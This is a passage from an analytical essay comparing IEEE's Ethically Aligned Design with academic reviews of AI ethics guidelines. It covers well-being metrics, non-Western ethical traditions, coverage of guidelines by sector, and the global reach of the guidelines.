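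The experiment is a fair reason to doubt that a list of principles will change an engineer's mind, and EAD's eight principles may do no better. But it tested a different document. IEEE also wrote much of EAD for lawmakers and standards committees, so EAD is meant to work through laws and standards as well as by being read. The argument about avoiding regulation doesn't apply to EAD very well either, despite the industry label. In the first edition, IEEE advises governments to "regulate to ensure public safety and responsible system design".

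Hagendorff also complains that guidelines are too abstract for engineers to apply, and his table lists no technical notes for either edition of EAD. This is rather harsh on version 1, which includes proposals for care robots and data recorders. He would like ethicists to work at that level of detail, and he cites as a model a proposal for standard datasheets that describe the data used to train AI. IEEE's standards projects have a similar aim. To find out whether EAD changed anything, one would have to study whether companies that use those standards build their products differently.

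## Where did EAD's content differ, and do later studies agree?

Two subjects in EAD's first edition barely appear when researchers count categories. One is IEEE's argument for judging AI by its effect on well-being, not only by economic output. The other is a chapter on what various ethical traditions, several of them non-Western, could add to design. Later studies agree that EAD is unusually broad, but they classify IEEE differently than Hagendorff does, and one expresses doubt that companies could carry out the well-being proposal.

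### Measuring success by well-being

In the 22-page chapter on well-being, IEEE argues that AI developers mostly measure success by profit, gross domestic product (GDP), consumption and occupational safety, and that these measures leave out much of what makes a life go well. GDP can even rise while people suffer. IEEE gives the example of forced labour, which adds to a country's output and had about 21 million victims in 2012.

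IEEE lists ten areas of life to consider, among them physical health, work, community, culture and the environment, and describes four kinds of indicator. It doesn't propose an index of its own or endorse an existing one. One of its hypothetical products is a companion robot for old people, which might leave them lonelier if its makers rushed it to market. The last column of the table shows how the indicators could apply to this robot.

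| Kind of indicator | Examples IEEE gives | Possible use for a companion robot |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | European Social Survey, Bhutan's Gross National Happiness survey | Ask residents how lonely they feel before and after they get the robot |
| Objective conditions | UN Sustainable Development Goal indicators, OECD Better Life Index | Record residents' health and how many visitors they have |
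| Composite indices | UN Human Development Index, Social Progress Index | Combine loneliness, health and visits in one score |
| Social media data | Hedonometer, World Well-Being Project | Follow the mood of public posts in places that adopt the robot |

A designer would start by writing down who the product is for and which uses are typical, possible or unacceptable. The designer would then consult the people it will affect, including those who never use it, choose indicators of well-being with them, and measure well-being before and after the launch. If well-being falls by those people's own standards, the makers should be ready to change or withdraw the product. IEEE also suggests building indicators into a system's goals, so that teaching software would aim for pupils' emotional well-being as well as their learning. Someone would still have to decide how to weight the goals.

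People also disagree about what is good for them. IEEE cites a project in which some wheelchair users were delighted by a smart wheelchair, while others expected it to leave them more isolated. An average score would hide that disagreement, so IEEE wants users, designers and critics to discuss the indicators together, with trained facilitators to keep the more powerful from dominating. It also warns that governments could use well-being figures to excuse abuses, such as mistreating refugees to "preserve" a national culture, and so says human rights should be "the floor, and not the ceiling", meaning a minimum standard.

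The OECD's AI principles also mention well-being. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) quotes their call for "inclusive growth, sustainable development, and well-being". A study that only recorded whether a document mentions well-being would score the two documents the same. But the OECD names growth as a goal, while IEEE's main point is that growth figures are a poor guide to how people are doing. The two organisations are closer on measurement, since IEEE refers designers to the OECD's Better Life Index and its guidelines on measuring subjective well-being.

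Hagendorff seems to have missed one passage in this chapter. He gave the first edition no mark for hidden costs such as energy use, but IEEE names "the immense power needs of network computing" as a cause of environmental damage and adds that AI systems can also cause such damage. Under his one-paragraph rule, the passage was at least a borderline case.

### What the ethical traditions add

The chapter on classical ethics is 32 pages long. Its committee wanted engineers to learn ethics much as they learn other tools, with checklists, flowcharts and increasingly difficult cases. The table lists the main traditions and what IEEE hopes to gain from each.

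| Tradition | Central idea | What it should add to design |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | People flourish by practising good habits | Learning from experience as well as following fixed rules; a check on commercial excess |
| Duty ethics (Kant) | Never treat people merely as a means | Telling people when they are dealing with a machine; leaving room for human judgement |
| Utilitarianism | Do what brings the most benefit to the most people | Attention to long-term effects, including those on jobs |
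| Ethics of care | Relationships are basic to human life | Asking whether people will come to care for the robots that look after them |
| Buddhism | Reduce suffering; no self exists independently | Guidance about good relationships in place of absolute rules |
| Ubuntu (sub-Saharan Africa) | A person is a person through other people | Asking what a system does to the community around it |
| Shinto (Japan) | Everything has a spirit, including machines | A view of robots as part of nature, not as counterfeits of it |

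Some of these ideas would change how a designer thinks about familiar principles such as privacy. Privacy is usually an individual right, but in the Buddhist account there is no independent self to protect, and privacy instead protects values that a society needs to function well. A designer who took this seriously might decide that one customer's consent is not enough to share genetic data, because the data also reveals something about the customer's relatives.

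Ubuntu differs in a similar way from the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group. *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines* (Héder, 2020) quotes the group's principle on preventing harm, which is that AI should not "adversely affect human beings". An automated clinic could treat every patient in a village well and still remove a place where neighbours used to meet. Someone checking for harm to individual patients might find nothing wrong, whereas someone applying Ubuntu would first ask about the loss to the village. IEEE also sees a danger in Ubuntu's approach, since a community can exclude people who don't meet its standards.

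The non-Western sections are less developed than the Western ones. Kant's ethics leads to fairly specific requirements, such as not cutting back on testing to save money. For Ubuntu, the committee found "very little research, if any at all" on AI and mainly recommended more research and close work with the communities concerned. It called Shinto worth exploring but not necessarily applicable elsewhere. Confucianism is listed among the traditions at the start of the chapter but has no section of its own.

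The committee also contrasts Buddhism with "scientifically led ethical discourse" and calls Buddhism a worldview whose goal believers simply accept. This judgement is odd in a part of the book that opens by criticising the Western monopoly on ethics. Buddhist philosophers have argued about such questions for centuries and would probably reject it.

Of all this, Hagendorff's table records only a mark for cultural differences.

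### Breadth, depth and sector

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, tried to record more than whether a document mentioned a topic. They found 224 documents and kept 112, from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. If a document had several versions, they used only the latest from that period. EAD would therefore count once, as the first edition, whereas the studies by Jobin and Hagendorff counted it twice.

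Two researchers read each document and independently scored it on 25 topics, then met to settle their differences. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing, and 2 if the document covered it substantively. Coverage counted as substantive only if the topic had its own section or principle, or if the document gave at least two of a definition, an explanation of why the topic matters, and advice on what to do.

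This is more informative than a tick, but the team did not want to penalise short documents, so one clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2, the same score as EAD's whole law chapter. The scores show which topics an organisation took seriously given the length of its document, but they are a poor guide to how much a reader could learn from it.

Schiff and colleagues compared governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and counted professional associations as NGOs. The 2020 paper from the same project lists IEEE among the NGOs, with the Royal Society and the Future of Life Institute. That category suits a membership body much better than Hagendorff's "industry" label.

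The NGO and government documents covered more topics than the company ones, and in greater depth. They also dealt more with law, and more people helped draft them. Companies concentrated on problems that seem to have technical solutions, such as biased algorithms, while governments stressed unemployment and economic growth. EAD fits the NGO pattern well, with its long law chapter and two rounds of public comment.

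In a summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), the team also notes that documents from all three sectors rarely cover one of its 25 topics, the psychological impacts of AI. EAD does cover them, in a chapter on systems that detect or influence emotion and in a set of well-being indicators that includes mental health.

In their 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues also distinguish six motives for publishing guidelines, including gaining a competitive advantage, heading off regulation and appearing to be a leader. They give EAD as a likely example of genuine concern for society, though they admit they have no systematic way to tell real motives from stated ones. They doubt how much NGOs can achieve, since NGOs have to persuade the companies and governments that make most of the decisions.

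### The requirements beneath the principles

Knowing that 73 guidelines mention transparency doesn't tell a developer what to do, so Ryan and Stahl (2021), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, collected the instructions that guidelines give under each principle. They used 82 guidelines from Jobin's sample and nine others. They kept Jobin's eleven principles but divided most of them into narrower headings, and they left near-synonyms such as "explainability" and "interpretability" separate when the guidelines discussed them separately.

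Their section on transparency includes two requirements from EAD. One is that people should be able to trace any harm back to its cause, which they cite to a 2017 edition, presumably version 2. The other, from the first edition, is that organisations should understand how a system reached a decision, and how human oversight prevents or deals with harm from systems whose workings are hidden.

IEEE put the requirement to trace harm under Human Benefit in version 1 of EAD, but Ryan and Stahl classified it by its content and put it under transparency.

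Their method is less helpful for EAD's more unusual content. Well-being is one of six headings under beneficence, alongside peace and the common good, and there is no heading for ethical traditions. They also cite only a few guidelines for each requirement, so EAD may include a requirement even if they don't cite EAD for it. They didn't check whether the requirements are justified or consistent with each other, so the result is closer to a catalogue than to a code that a company could adopt as it stands.

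### Would it apply to a water boiler?

Héder closely read seven guidelines: EAD's first edition, the Beijing AI Principles, a report by the Obama administration, and the guidelines of the OECD, the European Commission's expert group, Google and Microsoft. He included EAD partly because Hagendorff had found 18 issues in it, and partly because it would contribute to IEEE's standards, which he expected engineers to follow.

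Héder tested how much of this guidance is specific to AI by replacing "AI" with "water boiler" and checking whether the sentence still made sense. IEEE's principle of Effectiveness does, because boiler makers should also provide evidence that their product is fit for its purpose. Transparency doesn't, because a boiler makes no decisions whose basis anyone would want to discover. He concludes that transparency and human oversight are the concerns most specific to AI.

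Competence would probably apply to boilers too, since Héder counts operator training among the most generic advice. If so, two of the three principles that IEEE added in 2019 are ordinary engineering rules. Schiff and his colleagues leave out the same two when they list EAD's main topics. Héder doesn't think such rules are wrong, and he accepts that having everything in one place can be useful, but he complains that guideline writers could have referred to existing engineering rules instead of reinventing them.

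EAD's well-being principle would still make sense if applied to boilers, but nobody asks boiler makers to treat human well-being as a primary measure of success. They may pursue profit as long as they obey the law. IEEE therefore expects more of AI developers than society expects of other manufacturers. Héder finds a similar recommendation in the EU guidelines and related ideas in those from Google, Microsoft and Beijing, but EAD covers measurement in far more detail than a short list of principles can.

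He has three doubts about the idea. It may conflict with the profit motive that drives innovation, it may be too inexact for a company to implement, and if it became binding, developers would have a reason to claim that their products weren't AI. The last problem affects any rule that applies only to AI. The inexactness is more specific to EAD, and IEEE partly addresses it with step-by-step advice and P7010, a standards project on well-being metrics. But because IEEE leaves the choice of indicators open, a company could pick the ones that make its product look good, so much depends on whether the people affected have a real say in the choice.

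### How global was EAD?

IEEE refers to Aristotle, Kant, Shinto, Confucian thought and Ubuntu on the opening page of the first edition. Studies of where guidelines come from find a much narrower geographic range. In 2020, Schiff and colleagues examined 88 documents, including 50 from governments and intergovernmental bodies. Those 50 were written mainly in the Global North. Schiff and colleagues worried that subjects important to poorer countries, such as agriculture and basic infrastructure, would get too little attention.

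Corrêa and colleagues found much the same in a sample more than twice as large. Ten researchers coded 200 documents from 37 countries, and one of them then reviewed all the documents using 17 groups of principles. The United States produced 58 of the documents, while South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 4.5 percent. The researchers suspect that language barriers and a focus on formal guidelines caused them to miss discussions elsewhere. Their article mentions EAD only as an example from Jobin's sample, and the coding of individual documents is in an online database rather than the article.

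Both teams assign a document to the country of the organisation behind it. That rule makes EAD American wherever its contributors live, so we can't tell from these figures whether it was global. The 2021 study by Schiff and colleagues scores participation separately, giving higher scores to documents that involved more people and organisations and invited public comment. EAD meets those conditions easily, but the score doesn't depend on where the participants come from.

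The list of contributors to the chapter on ethical traditions is more direct evidence. IEEE names 26 people, six of whom worked in Thailand, Mexico, Brazil, China or South Africa. A seventh was partly based in Taiwan. Most of the others were at European or North American institutions, and none was at a Japanese one, although the chapter has a section on Shinto. The group is more varied than the country counts suggest, but still mostly Western.

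Héder praises IEEE and the EU group as the only two of the seven he compares to ask for comments, but objects that professionals in the field are a small subculture compared with everyone AI affects. A writer for *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) more generously credits EAD to "experts and concerned citizens from different parts of the world". Both descriptions can be true, since a thousand volunteers may come from many countries and still have similar jobs and education.

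The committee on classical ethics anticipated some of this criticism. It argued that "Western ethics" is itself a jumble of conflicting ideas, and that liberal democratic values were designed to accommodate differences. But it conceded that a bias towards Western values persists in practice, especially in standardisation. It quoted one of its members, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who warns that standards based on liberal values can make local ones seem illegitimate. His warning also applies to IEEE's project, which was meant to produce standards. In a note, IEEE adds that the chapter could not cover all the world's traditions and that future editions, which have not appeared, would include Judaism and Islam.
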